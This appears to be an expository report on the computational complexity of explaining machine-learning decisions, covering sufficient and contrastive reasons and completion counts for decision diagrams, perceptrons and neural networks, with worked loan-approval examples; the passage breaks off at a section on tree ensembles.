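# The computational complexity of explaining machine-learning models, and how the input distribution changes it

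## Models, explanation queries and complexity classes

Theoretical computer scientists who study the computational complexity of explanation treat an explanation of a machine-learning model's decision as the answer to a precisely stated question about the model. They ask whether any algorithm can answer such questions quickly for every model of a given type. The field is young. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (2026) reviews results on counterfactuals (altered inputs that get a different decision) and semifactuals (altered inputs that get the same one), and reports that the complexity is still unknown in many cases.

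Suppose a lender decides on loans using three true (1) or false (0) facts about the applicant: a steady income (x₁), a clean repayment record (x₂) and a guarantor (x₃). The lender's model approves an application when x₁ is true and at least one of x₂ and x₃ is true. It refuses an applicant who has a steady income but no clean record or guarantor, x = (1, 0, 0). She could ask at least three questions about the refusal.

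- What is the least that would have to change for an approval? One fact: a guarantor would do, and so would a clean record.
- Which of her facts settle the refusal, whatever the others are? The bad record and the missing guarantor do so together, since with both in place the income makes no difference. No single fact is enough.
- Given only that an applicant has a steady income, how many of the possible cases end in approval? Three of the four combinations of x₂ and x₃.

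*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) opens with the same three kinds of question, asked about an automated journal editor's rejection of a paper. Each question has a definite answer, which for the lender can be found by listing all eight possible applicants. This method quickly becomes impractical as the number of features grows. With 60 yes/no features there are 2⁶⁰ possible inputs, more than the number of seconds since the universe began. The interesting question is whether a cleverer method can avoid the enumeration.

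### The setting

In the standard setting, an input x is a list of n features, each 0 or 1, and a classifier f assigns 0 or 1 to every such list. An explanation query is a function that takes f and x, sometimes with an extra argument such as a number k or a set of features, and returns either a yes-or-no answer or a number. In *Hard to Explain*, Amir, Bassan and Katz (2024) use the same Boolean setting for clarity and add that many of their findings also apply to real-valued data.

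The applicant wants to know what to change, but the usual yes/no question is whether changing at most k features can flip the decision. If this question is hard, finding the smallest change is also hard, because anyone who had the smallest change could compare its size with k. Where Barceló and colleagues find a fast algorithm for the yes/no question, it can also output the change.

In this report, an algorithm is fast, or *tractable*, if its running time is bounded by a polynomial in the size of the model and the input. The size of the model depends on how it is represented. If the lender stored its model as a table with one row for every possible applicant, enumeration would be tractable, because the table itself would have 2ⁿ rows. Explanation becomes hard only when a model represents a large table with a short description, and the classes of model below differ in how they do this.

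### Four classes of model

A decision tree tests one feature at its root, follows the branch for that feature's value, and continues in the same way until it reaches a leaf, which gives the decision. The lender's tree first tests x₁ and refuses if it is 0. If x₁ is 1, the tree tests x₂ and approves if it is 1. If x₂ is 0, the tree tests x₃, and the value of x₃ determines the decision.

A free binary decision diagram (FBDD) generalizes a decision tree by letting different paths lead to the same node and share everything below it, but no path may test the same feature twice. Sharing can make an FBDD far smaller than a decision tree for the same function. One example is parity, the question of whether the number of 1s among n features is odd. A decision tree for parity has to test every feature on every path, because any untested feature could reverse the answer, so for 20 features it needs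 2²⁰ leaves, over a million. An FBDD only has to track whether the count so far is odd or even, so 39 test nodes are enough. Because a decision tree is an FBDD without sharing, algorithms for FBDDs also work on trees, and hardness results for trees also apply to FBDDs.

A perceptron is a linear classifier. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and outputs 1 if the total is at least zero. The lender's rule, which approves when 2x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 3 ≥ 0, is also a perceptron. No perceptron can compute the parity of two features. With weights w₁ and w₂ and bias b, it would need w₁ + b ≥ 0 and w₂ + b ≥ 0 to output 1 when exactly one feature is on, and b < 0 and w₁ + w₂ + b < 0 to output 0 when neither or both are on. Adding the first pair of inequalities gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≥ 0, which contradicts the sum of the second pair, w₁ + w₂ + 2b < 0.

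A multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a neural network with layers of intermediate units between the features and the output. Each of these units computes a weighted sum plus a bias and applies the function relu(z) = max(0, z). Two such units are enough to compute the parity of x₁ and x₂, which a perceptron cannot compute. If h₁ = relu(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = relu(x₁ + x₂ − 1), the network outputs 1 when h₁ − 2h₂ − 1 ≥ 0 and 0 otherwise.

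MLPs can compute much more than parity. The unit relu(1 − x) computes NOT, and relu(x₁ + … + xₙ − (n − 1)) computes AND, since it outputs 1 only if all n inputs are 1. NOT and AND are enough to build any logical formula, and Barceló and colleagues prove that one can translate any Boolean circuit into an equivalent MLP in polynomial time. Most hardness results for networks rely on this translation. If a property of logical formulas is hard to determine, the same property of MLPs is at least as hard to determine.

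The size of an FBDD is its number of edges. The size of a perceptron or MLP is the total number of bits needed to write its weights and biases in binary, so a weight of one million adds about 20 bits.

### Six complexity classes

A complexity class is a set of problems that can be solved within a given resource limit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* describes the standard convention of measuring the worst case, which is the longest running time over all inputs of a given size.

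**P** is the class of yes/no problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve. Evaluating a model is in P for all four model classes, since running an input through a tree or a network takes one pass.

**NP** is the class of yes-or-no problems where every yes answer has a short proof that can be checked in polynomial time, even if finding the proof is hard. The typical example is satisfiability (SAT), the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a logical formula's variables makes the formula true. Such an assignment is the proof. The applicant's question about the smallest change is also in NP, because a changed input that differs in at most k features and gets the other decision proves that the answer is yes.

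**coNP** is the counterpart of NP for problems where a *no* answer has a short proof. A typical example is validity, the problem of deciding whether a formula is true under every assignment. One falsifying assignment proves that the answer is *no*, but no comparably short proof of a *yes* is known in general. Deciding whether a given set of features settles a model's decision is a problem of this kind, because a single way of filling in the other features that reverses the decision refutes the claim.

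A typical problem in **Σ₂ᵖ** (read "sigma-two-p") is to decide whether a formula of the form "there is a y such that for all z, φ(y, z)" is true, where y and z each stand for several variables. Guessing y is not enough, because checking the guess is itself a coNP problem. Equivalently, Σ₂ᵖ is NP with an oracle, an imaginary subroutine that answers NP questions in one step. The question "Is there a set of at most k features that settles the decision?" has this form, since it means "Is there a set such that for all values of the remaining features, the decision stays the same?" Σ₂ᵖ is the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, which continues with further alternations of "there is" and "for all".

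**#P** ("sharp-P") is a class of counting problems. The typical one is #SAT, the problem of counting the assignments that satisfy a formula. The lender's rule x₁ ∧ (x₂ ∨ x₃), for example, has three satisfying assignments. Counting them is at least as hard as deciding whether any exist, since one exists exactly when the count is not zero. Counting appears to be much harder, because by a theorem of Seinosuke Toda, a polynomial-time algorithm with an oracle for counting could solve every problem in the polynomial hierarchy.

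The answers to #P problems are numbers, which can't be compared directly with yes/no answers, so theorists often use a decision class called PP instead. Darwiche (2020), in *Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI*, gives its standard problem as MAJSAT, which is to decide whether the majority of assignments satisfy a formula. Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, in *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning*, describe **NP^PP** as the class of problems that one can solve by guessing an answer and checking the guess with a PP computation. They introduced its typical problem, E-MAJSAT, which is to decide whether one can set the first k variables of a formula so that most assignments to the rest satisfy it. For the lender's rule with k = 1, the answer is yes, because setting x₁ to 1 makes three of the four remaining assignments work. E-MAJSAT is plain SAT when k covers all the variables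 and MAJSAT when k = 0. NP^PP becomes important for explanations that need to hold only for most inputs.

### Reductions, hardness and what they assume

The tool for proving a problem intractable is the reduction, a polynomial-time translation of instances of one problem into instances of another that preserves the answer. If problem A reduces to problem B, a fast algorithm for B yields a fast algorithm for A, so B is at least as hard as A.

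A short argument shows that a fast algorithm for the smallest-change question on MLPs would also give a fast algorithm for SAT. Given a formula φ with n variables, we first evaluate it with every variable false. If the result is true, φ is satisfiable. Otherwise, we translate φ into an MLP with the units described above, which assigns 0 to the all-zero input, and ask whether changing at most n features of that input can flip the decision. Since the input has only n features, these changes can produce any assignment, so the answer is yes exactly when φ is satisfiable.

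A problem is *hard* for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it, and *complete* for the class if it also belongs to the class. Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin independently proved in the early 1970s that SAT is NP-complete. Because reductions compose, a single reduction from SAT is enough to show that a new problem is NP-hard. The reduction above therefore shows that the smallest-change question on MLPs is NP-hard.

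A problem's hardness depends on which inputs it allows, and restricting them can make the problem easy, sometimes unexpectedly. SAT stays NP-complete when every formula is a conjunction of clauses with three literals each (a literal is a variable or its negation). *MAJORITY-3SAT (and Related Problems) in Polynomial Time* (2021) proves that the majority question on these formulas is in P, although it might seem harder than SAT.

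Mathematicians have not proved that P differs from NP, or that NP differs from coNP, though most expect both. An NP-hard problem therefore has no polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP, in which case every problem in the polynomial hierarchy, including those in Σ₂ᵖ, would also have one. #P-hardness is somewhat stronger evidence of intractability, because counting might remain hard even if P = NP. Polynomial time is also only a rough guide to what is feasible. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, a running time of n¹⁰⁰⁰ counts as polynomial, and some NP-hard problems are easy on most instances that arise in practice.

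### Interpretability as complexity, and three things it depends on

Machine-learning practitioners often say that decision trees and linear models are more interpretable than neural networks, usually without a definition that would make the claim testable. Barceló and colleagues propose a definition based on computational complexity. For a query Q, a class of models C₁ is *strictly more c-interpretable* than a class C₂ (the c stands for complexity) if Q is in a complexity class K₁ for models from C₁ and hard for a class K₂ for models from C₂, where K₁ is strictly contained in K₂. For example, if a query is in P for trees and NP-hard for networks, trees are strictly more c-interpretable for that query, assuming P ≠ NP. Some comparisons need a stronger assumption. Ranking a class whose query is in NP above one whose query is Σ₂ᵖ-hard requires NP ≠ Σ₂ᵖ, which is equivalent to NP ≠ coNP.

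The definition compares classes of models and can't be applied to a single trained network, because the growth of running time with size makes sense only over a family of growing models. By this definition, FBDDs are more interpretable than MLPs for all three of the applicant's questions, but the order of perceptrons and FBDDs depends on the question. Barceló and colleagues do not claim to have found the right notion of interpretability, and present their results as a study of how far a formal notion agrees with a subjective one.

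The complexity of explaining a model's decisions depends on both the class of model and the form of explanation. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025) analyses decision trees, rule-based models and ensembles of them. It finds that even for these supposedly transparent models, some kinds of explanation can be computationally prohibitive, while others have efficient algorithms under certain conditions.

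Amir and colleagues argue for a third factor, the distribution of inputs over which the explanation has to hold. The refused applicant shows why it might matter. Over all eight possible applicants, no single fact is enough to guarantee her refusal. But suppose guarantors only sign for people with a clean record. Then no applicant has both a bad record and a guarantor, and once the lender excludes that combination, a bad record is enough to guarantee refusal. The smallest sufficient explanation shrinks from two facts to one, although the model and the question haven't changed. However, the algorithm that looks for it now has to take account of which applicants can occur.

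## Three basic explanations and how hard each is to compute

The applicant's three questions correspond to three queries about a model f and an input x. Let S be a set of features and S̄ the set of all other features. The input x[S←z] takes its values for the features in S from another input z and the rest from x.

A *sufficient reason* for the decision f(x) is a set S that keeps the decision the same whatever values the other features take:

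f(x[S̄←z]) = f(x) for every z in {0,1}ⁿ.

A *contrastive reason* is a set S whose features can take values that reverse the decision:

f(x[S←z]) ≠ f(x) for some z in {0,1}ⁿ.

The *completion count* of S is the number of ways of filling in the features outside S that the model accepts:

c(S) = the number of inputs x′ in {0,1}ⁿ that agree with x on S and have f(x′) = 1.

Barceló and colleagues count the accepted completions, while Amir and colleagues count the completions that reverse the decision. The difference doesn't matter, because m unfixed features have 2ᵐ completions in total, and subtracting either count from 2ᵐ gives the other.

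A set of features S is a sufficient reason exactly when all completions of S get the same decision as x, or equivalently, when its complement S̄ is not a contrastive reason. Every sufficient reason therefore shares at least one feature with every contrastive reason. Otherwise, one could reverse the decision without changing any of the features that are supposed to guarantee it.

Adding features to a reason of either kind gives another reason of the same kind. The set of all n features is therefore always a sufficient reason, but a useless one, so the interesting reasons are small. All three definitions range over all 2ⁿ inputs, including combinations of feature values that no real applicant could have.

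### A worked example

The lender's rule is again f(x) = x₁ ∧ (x₂ ∨ x₃), and an approved applicant has a steady income, a clean record and a guarantor, so x = (1, 1, 1). The three features have eight subsets to consider.

| Features fixed at 1 | Completions | Approved | Sufficient reason? |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 8 | 3 | no |
| {1} | 4 | 3 | no |
| {2} | 4 | 2 | no |
| {3} | 4 | 2 | no |
| {1, 2} | 2 | 2 | yes |
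| {1, 3} | 2 | 2 | yes |
| {2, 3} | 2 | 1 | no |
| {1, 2, 3} | 1 | 1 | yes |

The smallest sufficient reasons are {1, 2} (the income and the clean record) and {1, 3} (the income and the guarantor). When only the income is fixed, the completion count is 3 out of 4 (row {1}).

The same table shows that {1} is contrastive, because its complement, {2, 3}, is not sufficient. No contrastive reason could be smaller, so the smallest change is to lose the income. {2, 3} is also contrastive, since the lender would refuse an applicant who lost both the clean record and the guarantor. Neither {2} nor {3} is contrastive by itself.

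Feature 1 appears in every sufficient reason, so it is also a contrastive reason by itself. Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, call a feature value *necessary* if it appears in every sufficient reason, and prove that changing one necessary value alone always reverses the decision. Changing several at once may not reverse it. In their example, the model accepts when z is 1 and x and y are equal. If all three are 1, every value is necessary, but changing x and y together doesn't change the decision.

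### The results

Barceló and colleagues determined the complexity of these queries for FBDDs, perceptrons and MLPs. They also included the simpler task of checking whether a given set S is a sufficient reason.

| Query | FBDDs | Perceptrons | MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change: is there a contrastive reason with at most k features? | P | P | NP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason: is there one with at most k features? | NP-complete | P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
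| Check: is S a sufficient reason? | P | P | coNP-complete |
| Completion count | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

MLPs are never easier than the other two classes. Perceptrons and FBDDs each have one hard entry, in different rows. Some of the results predate 2020, and the paper describes most of the proofs as relatively routine. The main exceptions are the two hardness results for smallest sufficient reasons, which need nontrivial constructions.

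### FBDDs: working up from the leaves

A small FBDD can represent a function with an enormous table of inputs, so a fast algorithm has to work on the diagram and not on the table. For the smallest change, the algorithm computes a number for each node: the fewest features one must change, among those tested from that node on, to reach a leaf with the opposite decision. A leaf gets 0 if it already carries the opposite decision and ∞ if it does not. At a test node, following the branch that agrees with x is free and following the other costs 1, so the node's number is

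min(cost of the 0-branch + number at its end, cost of the 1-branch + number at its end).

In the lender's tree, with x = (1, 1, 1), the node that tests x₃ has value min(1 + 0, 0 + ∞) = 1, because switching x₃ to 0 leads to refusal. The node above it tests x₂. Keeping x₂ at 1 leads to approval, which has value ∞, and switching it to 0 adds 1 and leads to the x₃ node, so the x₂ node has value min(1 + 1, 0 + ∞) = 2. At the root, switching x₁ to 0 adds 1 and leads to refusal, while keeping it at 1 leads to the x₂ node, so the answer is min(1 + 0, 0 + 2) = 1. The algorithm processes each node once, so its running time is linear in the size of the diagram.

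Counting works the same way, except that the value at each node is the fraction of completions that end in acceptance. A leaf has the value 0 or 1. A node that tests a fixed feature gets the value of the branch that matches the feature's fixed value, and a node that tests an unfixed feature gets the average of its two branches. With x₁ fixed at 1, the x₃ node gets 1/2, the x₂ node gets (1/2 + 1)/2 = 3/4, and the root also gets 3/4. Two unfixed features give 4 completions, so the count is 3/4 × 4 = 3.

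We can check whether S is a sufficient reason by deleting every branch that contradicts the fixed values. If all the leaves still reachable from the root give the same decision, S is sufficient. For S = {1, 2}, only the approving leaf below x₂ remains, so S is sufficient.

All three algorithms rely on the rule that no path tests a feature twice. Without it, a path could require x₁ = 0 at one node and x₁ = 1 further down, and the algorithms would include paths that no input can follow. An efficient algorithm that works without the rule is unlikely to exist, because a diagram with repeated tests could check the clauses of a logical formula one after another, and deciding whether any input reaches an accepting leaf would then be SAT.

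### Why a smallest sufficient reason is hard to find, even for a tree

The question of whether a tree has a sufficient reason with at most k features is in NP, because the set of features is itself a short proof that can be checked quickly. Finding such a set is hard, as Barceló and colleagues prove by a reduction from a graph problem.

The vertices of a directed graph without cycles can be numbered so that every edge runs from a lower number to a higher one. A set D of vertices is *dominating* if every vertex outside D has an incoming edge from a vertex in D. Deciding whether such a graph has a dominating set of at most k vertices is NP-complete.

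The reduction builds a decision tree with one feature per vertex. The tree tests the features in descending order for as long as they are 1, and accepts if all of them are. If the first 0 is at vertex i, the tree follows a side branch that accepts when at least one vertex with an edge into i has the value 1. Those vertices all have lower numbers than i, so the tree has not tested them yet and no path repeats a test. Each side branch is a chain of fewer than n tests, which keeps the tree small. The input to explain has every feature set to 1.

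The sufficient reasons for this input are exactly the dominating sets. Suppose D is dominating and we fix its features at 1. Whatever values the other features take, the first 0 on the path is at a vertex outside D, which has an incoming edge from D, so the side branch accepts. Now suppose that some vertex i outside D has no incoming edge from D. If we set the features above i to 1 and every other unfixed feature to 0, the path reaches i, turns into its side branch, meets only 0s and ends in rejection, so D is not a sufficient reason.

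For the graph 1 → 2 → 3, the resulting tree outputs x₁ if x₃ is 1 and x₂ otherwise. Every dominating set must contain vertex 1, because it has no incoming edges, and must also contain vertex 2 or vertex 3 to dominate vertex 3. The smallest dominating sets are therefore {1, 2} and {1, 3}, which are also the smallest sufficient reasons for (1, 1, 1).

Confirming that a proposed reason is the smallest is also hard, as *ExplAIner* (2026) proves for decision trees. The reduction starts with a tree, an input, and the question of whether any sufficient reason has at most k features. It adds k + 1 new features to the tree so that together they form a sufficient reason, and any reason with k features or fewer would have to come from the old tree. (One way is to test the new features first, accept if all are 1, and continue with a copy of the old tree at the first 0.) The new features then form a smallest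 sufficient reason exactly when the old tree has no sufficient reason for the input with at most k features.

### Irreducible reasons are much easier

A sufficient reason is *irreducible* if removing any single feature makes it insufficient. Every smallest sufficient reason is irreducible, though not every irreducible reason is smallest, and finding a smallest one is much harder than finding an irreducible one.

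We can find an irreducible reason by starting with all n features and going through them one at a time. We drop a feature if the remaining set is still a sufficient reason, and keep it otherwise. For the approved applicant, we keep feature 1 because {2, 3} is not sufficient, drop feature 2 because {1, 3} is sufficient, and keep feature 3 because {1} is not. The result is {1, 3}. Going through the features in the reverse order would have given {1, 2}.

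One pass is enough. If a feature was indispensable when the set was larger, it remains indispensable after the set has shrunk, because removing features can never turn an insufficient set into a sufficient one. The algorithm therefore makes exactly n checks. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) calls it the deletion-based algorithm and traces it back at least to the work of Leslie Valiant. ("Abductive explanation" is another name for a sufficient reason.)

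The deletion algorithm doesn't always find a smallest reason, because it never reconsiders a choice. Searching through the subsets would find one, but trying every set of 10 features out of 60 would take about 75 billion checks, compared with 60 for the deletion algorithm. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) states that for decision trees, where each check takes linear time, an irreducible reason can be found in polynomial time, but a smallest one can't unless P = NP.

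An irreducible reason can contain almost all the features even when a single feature is sufficient. Consider the rule x₁ ∨ (x₂ ∧ x₃ ∧ … ∧ x₂₀), which a decision tree with 20 test nodes can represent, and the input with all 20 features at 1. The smallest sufficient reason is {1}. But if the algorithm tries feature 1 first, it drops that feature, because the other 19 are sufficient together. It then can't drop any of the others, so it returns a reason with 19 features.

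A decision can also have more than one irreducible reason. Darwiche and Hirth give the example of a college that admits applicants who passed the entrance exam and also have an earlier application, a high grade average or work experience. Greg passed the exam, has applied before and has work experience, but his grades are not high. One irreducible reason for admitting him is that he passed the exam and has applied before. Another is that he passed the exam and has work experience. Each leaves out the other, so Darwiche and Hirth also define the *complete reason*, which joins all the irreducible ones with "or". Greg's complete reason is that he passed the exam and either has applied before or has work experience.

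Listing every irreducible reason can be impractical even for a small model. The rule (x₁ ∨ x₂) ∧ (x₃ ∨ x₄) ∧ … ∧ (x₅₉ ∨ x₆₀) has an FBDD with 60 test nodes. When every feature is 1, each irreducible reason consists of one feature from each pair, so there are 2³⁰ reasons, more than a billion.

Researchers don't use these terms consistently, which can cause confusion about the results. Darwiche and Hirth require a sufficient reason to be irreducible by definition, while Barceló and colleagues do not, and "minimal" can mean either irreducible or smallest. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* has a table on smallest sufficient reasons that lists decision trees as polynomial and FBDDs as NP-complete, but the entry for trees appears to be a result about irreducible reasons. For smallest reasons, the problem is NP-complete on trees too, as the dominating-set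 reduction shows and as Kozachinskiy (2023) restates in *Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees*.

### Perceptrons: sorting the weights

In a perceptron, each feature adds its own amount to the total regardless of the others. This makes both of the smallest-set problems easy.

Suppose the perceptron accepts x. The *importance* of feature i, written s(i), is the amount by which the total falls if we flip that feature, which is wᵢ if xᵢ = 1 and −wᵢ if xᵢ = 0. To see whether at most k changes can reverse the decision, we sort the features by importance and flip the top k, leaving out any with negative importance. No other choice of at most k features lowers the total further, so if the total is still not below zero, k changes can't reverse the decision. (If the perceptron rejects x, the same argument applies with the signs reversed.) The lender's perceptron, 2x₁ + x₂ + x₃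 − 3, has a total of 1 for the approved applicant, and the importances are 2, 1 and 1. Flipping x₁ brings the total to −1, so the perceptron refuses the applicant.

For a sufficient reason, the question is how low the total can go while the features in S stay fixed. Each unfixed feature does the most damage by taking the value 1 if its weight is negative and 0 otherwise. Fixing feature i at its current value prevents that damage. Going through the four combinations of xᵢ and the sign of wᵢ shows that this raises the worst possible total by s(i) if the importance is positive and by nothing otherwise. The worst total with S fixed is therefore

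b + (sum of all negative weights) + (sum of max(0, s(i)) over the features in S),

and S is a sufficient reason exactly when this is at least zero. To reach zero with as few features as possible, we take them in order of importance. The lender's worst total with nothing fixed is −3. Fixing feature 1 brings it to −1, and fixing either of the others as well brings it to 0, which gives {1, 2} or {1, 3}.

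Barceló and colleagues illustrate the ordering with the weights (3, −5, −2) and the input (1, 0, 1). With a bias of 0, the total is 1 and the perceptron accepts. The second feature is the most important, although its value is 0, because switching it on would subtract 5. The third feature has an importance of −2. It already has the value that lowers the total, so fixing it does not raise the lowest possible total. That total is −7 when no features are fixed. Fixing feature 2 raises it to −2, and also fixing feature 1 raises it to 1, so the smallest sufficient reason is {1, 2}.

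### Perceptrons: why counting is hard

The sorting algorithms only need the most extreme total a perceptron can reach. Counting completions requires knowing how many of the possible totals lie on each side of the threshold, which sorting doesn't help determine.

The proof of hardness uses the counting version of the knapsack problem, which is #P-complete. The problem is to count the selections of items that fit in a knapsack, given item sizes s₁, …, sₙ and a capacity k, all whole numbers. A perceptron with weights s₁, …, sₙ and bias −(k + 1) accepts a selection exactly when its total size is at least k + 1, which means it does not fit. If we could count the inputs that the perceptron accepts, we could subtract that count from 2ⁿ to get the number of selections that fit.

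The lender's perceptron is a small knapsack problem, with items of sizes 2, 1 and 1 and a capacity of 2. Five selections fit: nothing, the item of size 2, either of the small items, and both small items. The other three exceed the capacity and correspond to the three kinds of applicant the lender approves.

The hardness depends on large weights. If the weights are small whole numbers, there is a simple algorithm, which Barceló and colleagues apply after translating the perceptron into a knapsack. Let N(i, C) be the number of selections from the first i items with a total size of at most C. Each such selection either leaves out item i or includes it, so

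N(i, C) = N(i − 1, C) + N(i − 1, C − sᵢ).

Filling in a table of these numbers takes about n × k steps, which is polynomial in the *value* of k but not in the number of digits needed to write k. A 60-bit weight can be around 10¹⁸, and the table is then too large to fill in. But a perceptron with 1,000 features and whole-number weights between −127 and 127, which fit in 8 bits, needs a table of at most about 127 million entries, small enough for an ordinary computer.

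Even with large weights, a deterministic algorithm can get within a factor of 1 − ε of the true count, for any ε > 0, in time polynomial in 1/ε and the size of the perceptron. The #P-complete entry for perceptrons is therefore a fairly weak obstacle, since it applies only to exact counts with very large weights.

### Why neither trees nor perceptrons win on every query

In a perceptron, the benefit of fixing a feature doesn't depend on which other features are fixed, so one ranking of the features is enough to find a smallest sufficient reason. A decision tree has no such ranking. For example, in the rule "if x₃ is 1, output x₁, and otherwise output x₂", fixing x₂ has no benefit if x₃ is already fixed at 1 but is necessary if x₃ is free.

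For counting, trees have the advantage over perceptrons instead. Each path through a tree covers a separate group of inputs, and the number of untested features determines the group's size. Adding up these sizes gives the count. A perceptron has no such ready-made division. When its weights are small whole numbers, one can build the division by testing the features in order and merging partial inputs that have the same running total. This produces an FBDD with at most one node for each feature and running total, which is essentially the knapsack table in another form. With large weights, all 2ⁿ totals can be different, leaving nothing to merge.

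So the complexity results don't support a general claim that trees are more interpretable than linear models, or the reverse. Computationally, a lender would do better with a perceptron if it has to give every applicant the shortest possible guarantee, and with a tree if it has to report exact approval rates for groups of applicants.

### MLPs: one quantifier or two

The hardness results for MLPs all come from translating logical formulas into networks. The number of inputs the network accepts equals the number of assignments that satisfy the formula, so counting completions is as hard as #SAT. Checking a sufficient reason is as hard as deciding whether a formula is valid, because a formula is valid exactly when its network outputs 1 on some input and the empty set is a sufficient reason for that decision.

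For the smallest change, a reduction from SAT shows that it can be hard to find any input with the opposite decision. Barceló and colleagues use a different reduction, which shows that finding a *small* change is hard even when a large one is obvious. They reduce from vertex cover, the problem of deciding whether a graph has a set of at most k vertices that includes at least one end of every edge. The formula has a variable for each vertex and a clause (x_u ∨ x_v) for each edge. The network that computes it rejects the all-zero input and accepts the all-one input, so flipping every feature of the all-zero input always changes the decision. Flipping at most k features changes it exactly when the graph has a vertex cover of at most k vertices.

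Counting differs more between perceptrons and MLPs than their identical table entries suggest. The translation of formulas into MLPs uses only small integer weights, so counting for MLPs stays #P-complete even when the weights are small. Approximating the count is also hard, because an estimate within a constant factor is zero exactly when the count is zero, so computing one would determine whether the formula is satisfiable. An efficient approximation algorithm, even a randomized one, would therefore imply NP = RP, where RP is the class of problems that a randomized polynomial-time algorithm can solve without ever giving a false yes.

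Even approximately smallest changes are hard to compute for MLPs in the worst case. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* cites a theorem of Weng and colleagues that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a change within a factor of roughly ln n of the smallest one, where n is the number of neurons. The paper adds a result for a common variant of the problem, which minimizes the squared error between the output and a desired output plus a small multiple of the size of the change. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a value within even an exponentially large factor of the optimum for this objective, and this already holds for networks with a single hidden layer. The theorem is weaker than the huge factor suggests, because the penalty for missing the desired output can be far larger than the penalty for any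 change. An algorithm with a very loose guarantee would therefore still have to determine whether the desired output is attainable, which the reduction from SAT already showed to be hard.

Finding the smallest sufficient reason is harder than finding the smallest change because of the order of its quantifiers. A small change exists if there is a set S of at most k features and there is an input z that together reverse the decision. The two "there is" quantifiers merge into one, and a single changed input is enough to prove that such a change exists. A small sufficient reason exists if there is a set S of at most k features such that for all z the decision stays the same. For FBDDs and perceptrons, checking the "for all" condition for a given S takes polynomial time. For MLPs, this check is coNP-complete, so knowing S doesn't provide a quick way to verify it, and the problem is in Σ₂ᵖ.

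Barceló and colleagues show that it is also Σ₂ᵖ-hard by starting from a problem about formulas that are an "or" of several terms, each an "and" of literals. Christopher Umans proved that it is Σ₂ᵖ-complete to decide whether k or fewer literals from the last term can guarantee that the whole formula is true. This is almost the same as deciding whether a small sufficient reason exists. However, an input to a network must give every variable a value, so a sufficient reason might use variables that the last term doesn't mention.

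For the formula x₃ ∨ (x₁ ∧ x₂) with k = 1, the answer to Umans's problem is no, because neither x₁ nor x₂ guarantees the formula by itself. But {3} is a sufficient reason of size 1 for the input (1, 1, 1), so the two problems have different answers. To remove this mismatch, the reduction makes k + 1 copies of every variable outside the last term and requires all the corresponding copies of the formula to be true. The example becomes (x₃ ∨ (x₁ ∧ x₂)) ∧ (x₃′ ∨ (x₁ ∧ x₂)), and fixing x₃ alone no longer guarantees it, since x₃′ could be 0. In general, a set of at most k features must miss at least one copy's variables entirely, so only literals from the last term can guarantee that copy of the formula.

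Finding an irreducible reason for an MLP also avoids the second quantifier. The deletion algorithm still needs only n checks, but each check is now a coNP-complete problem. The task is therefore intractable in the worst case, although n calls to a fast SAT solver would be enough.

### Shallow and deep networks

The hardness proofs for MLPs work even for networks with a small, fixed number of layers, so the queries fall in the same standard complexity classes for shallow and deep networks. To find a difference, Barceló and colleagues use parameterized complexity, which measures how running time depends on a chosen parameter of the input separately from the input's overall size. For the smallest-change query, their parameter is k, the number of permitted changes.

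Trying every set of at most k changes takes roughly nᵏ steps. This is polynomial for any fixed k, but the exponent grows with k. A problem is *fixed-parameter tractable* if it has an algorithm whose running time is f(k) times a polynomial that doesn't depend on k. Vertex cover has such an algorithm, which takes time proportional to 2ᵏ times the size of the graph. Most theorists believe there is no such algorithm for the clique problem, which asks for k vertices that are all connected to each other, although both problems are NP-complete.

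Problems that appear not to be fixed-parameter tractable fall into a hierarchy of classes. The result on depth uses a version of this hierarchy called W(Maj). Its classes are based on circuits of majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1. The problem is to decide whether a circuit outputs 1 for some input with exactly k ones. The class W(Maj)[t] allows circuits of constant depth in which every path passes through at most t gates with many inputs.

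This hierarchy suits neural networks because two ReLU units can reproduce a majority gate. If s is the number of 1s among m inputs and ⌊m/2⌋ is m/2 rounded down, then relu(s − ⌊m/2⌋) − relu(s − ⌊m/2⌋ − 1) is 1 when s is more than m/2 and 0 otherwise. A network can therefore simulate a majority circuit using one layer for each level of the circuit. Converting a network back to a circuit takes more units, because a ReLU unit can output many different values and the proof replaces it with one threshold unit for each possible value. To keep the number of units polynomial, the paper limits each weight and bias to a number of digits at most proportional to the logarithm of the number of neurons.

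For these restricted networks with 3t + 3 layers, the smallest-change query is hard for W(Maj)[t] and belongs to W(Maj)[3t + 7]. The query is therefore in W(Maj)[10] for networks with 6 layers (t = 1) and hard for W(Maj)[11] for networks with 36 layers (t = 11). If W(Maj)[11] is strictly larger than W(Maj)[10], then 6-layer networks are strictly more c-interpretable than 36-layer networks for this query. The same argument separates 3t + 3 layers from 9t + 27 layers for every t, assuming W(Maj)[3t + 8] is strictly larger than W(Maj)[3t + 7].

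The separation depends on the unproved assumption that every class in the hierarchy is strictly larger than the one before. It doesn't separate 6-layer networks from 7-layer or 20-layer ones, and it covers only one of the queries. It also doesn't imply that shallow networks are easy to explain, since even for 6 layers that query is hard for W(Maj)[1], the lowest class in the hierarchy.

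## Tree ensembles, additive models, whole-model explanations and circuits

Many widely used models are ensembles, which combine simpler models. A random forest takes a majority vote among decision trees, and a boosted tree model weights each tree's vote. Practitioners usually regard one tree as interpretable and a forest as a black box. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) find in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* that complexity theory supports this view for large ensembles. For small ensembles, whether it does depends on the kind of model they combine.

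### Ensembles of many small models

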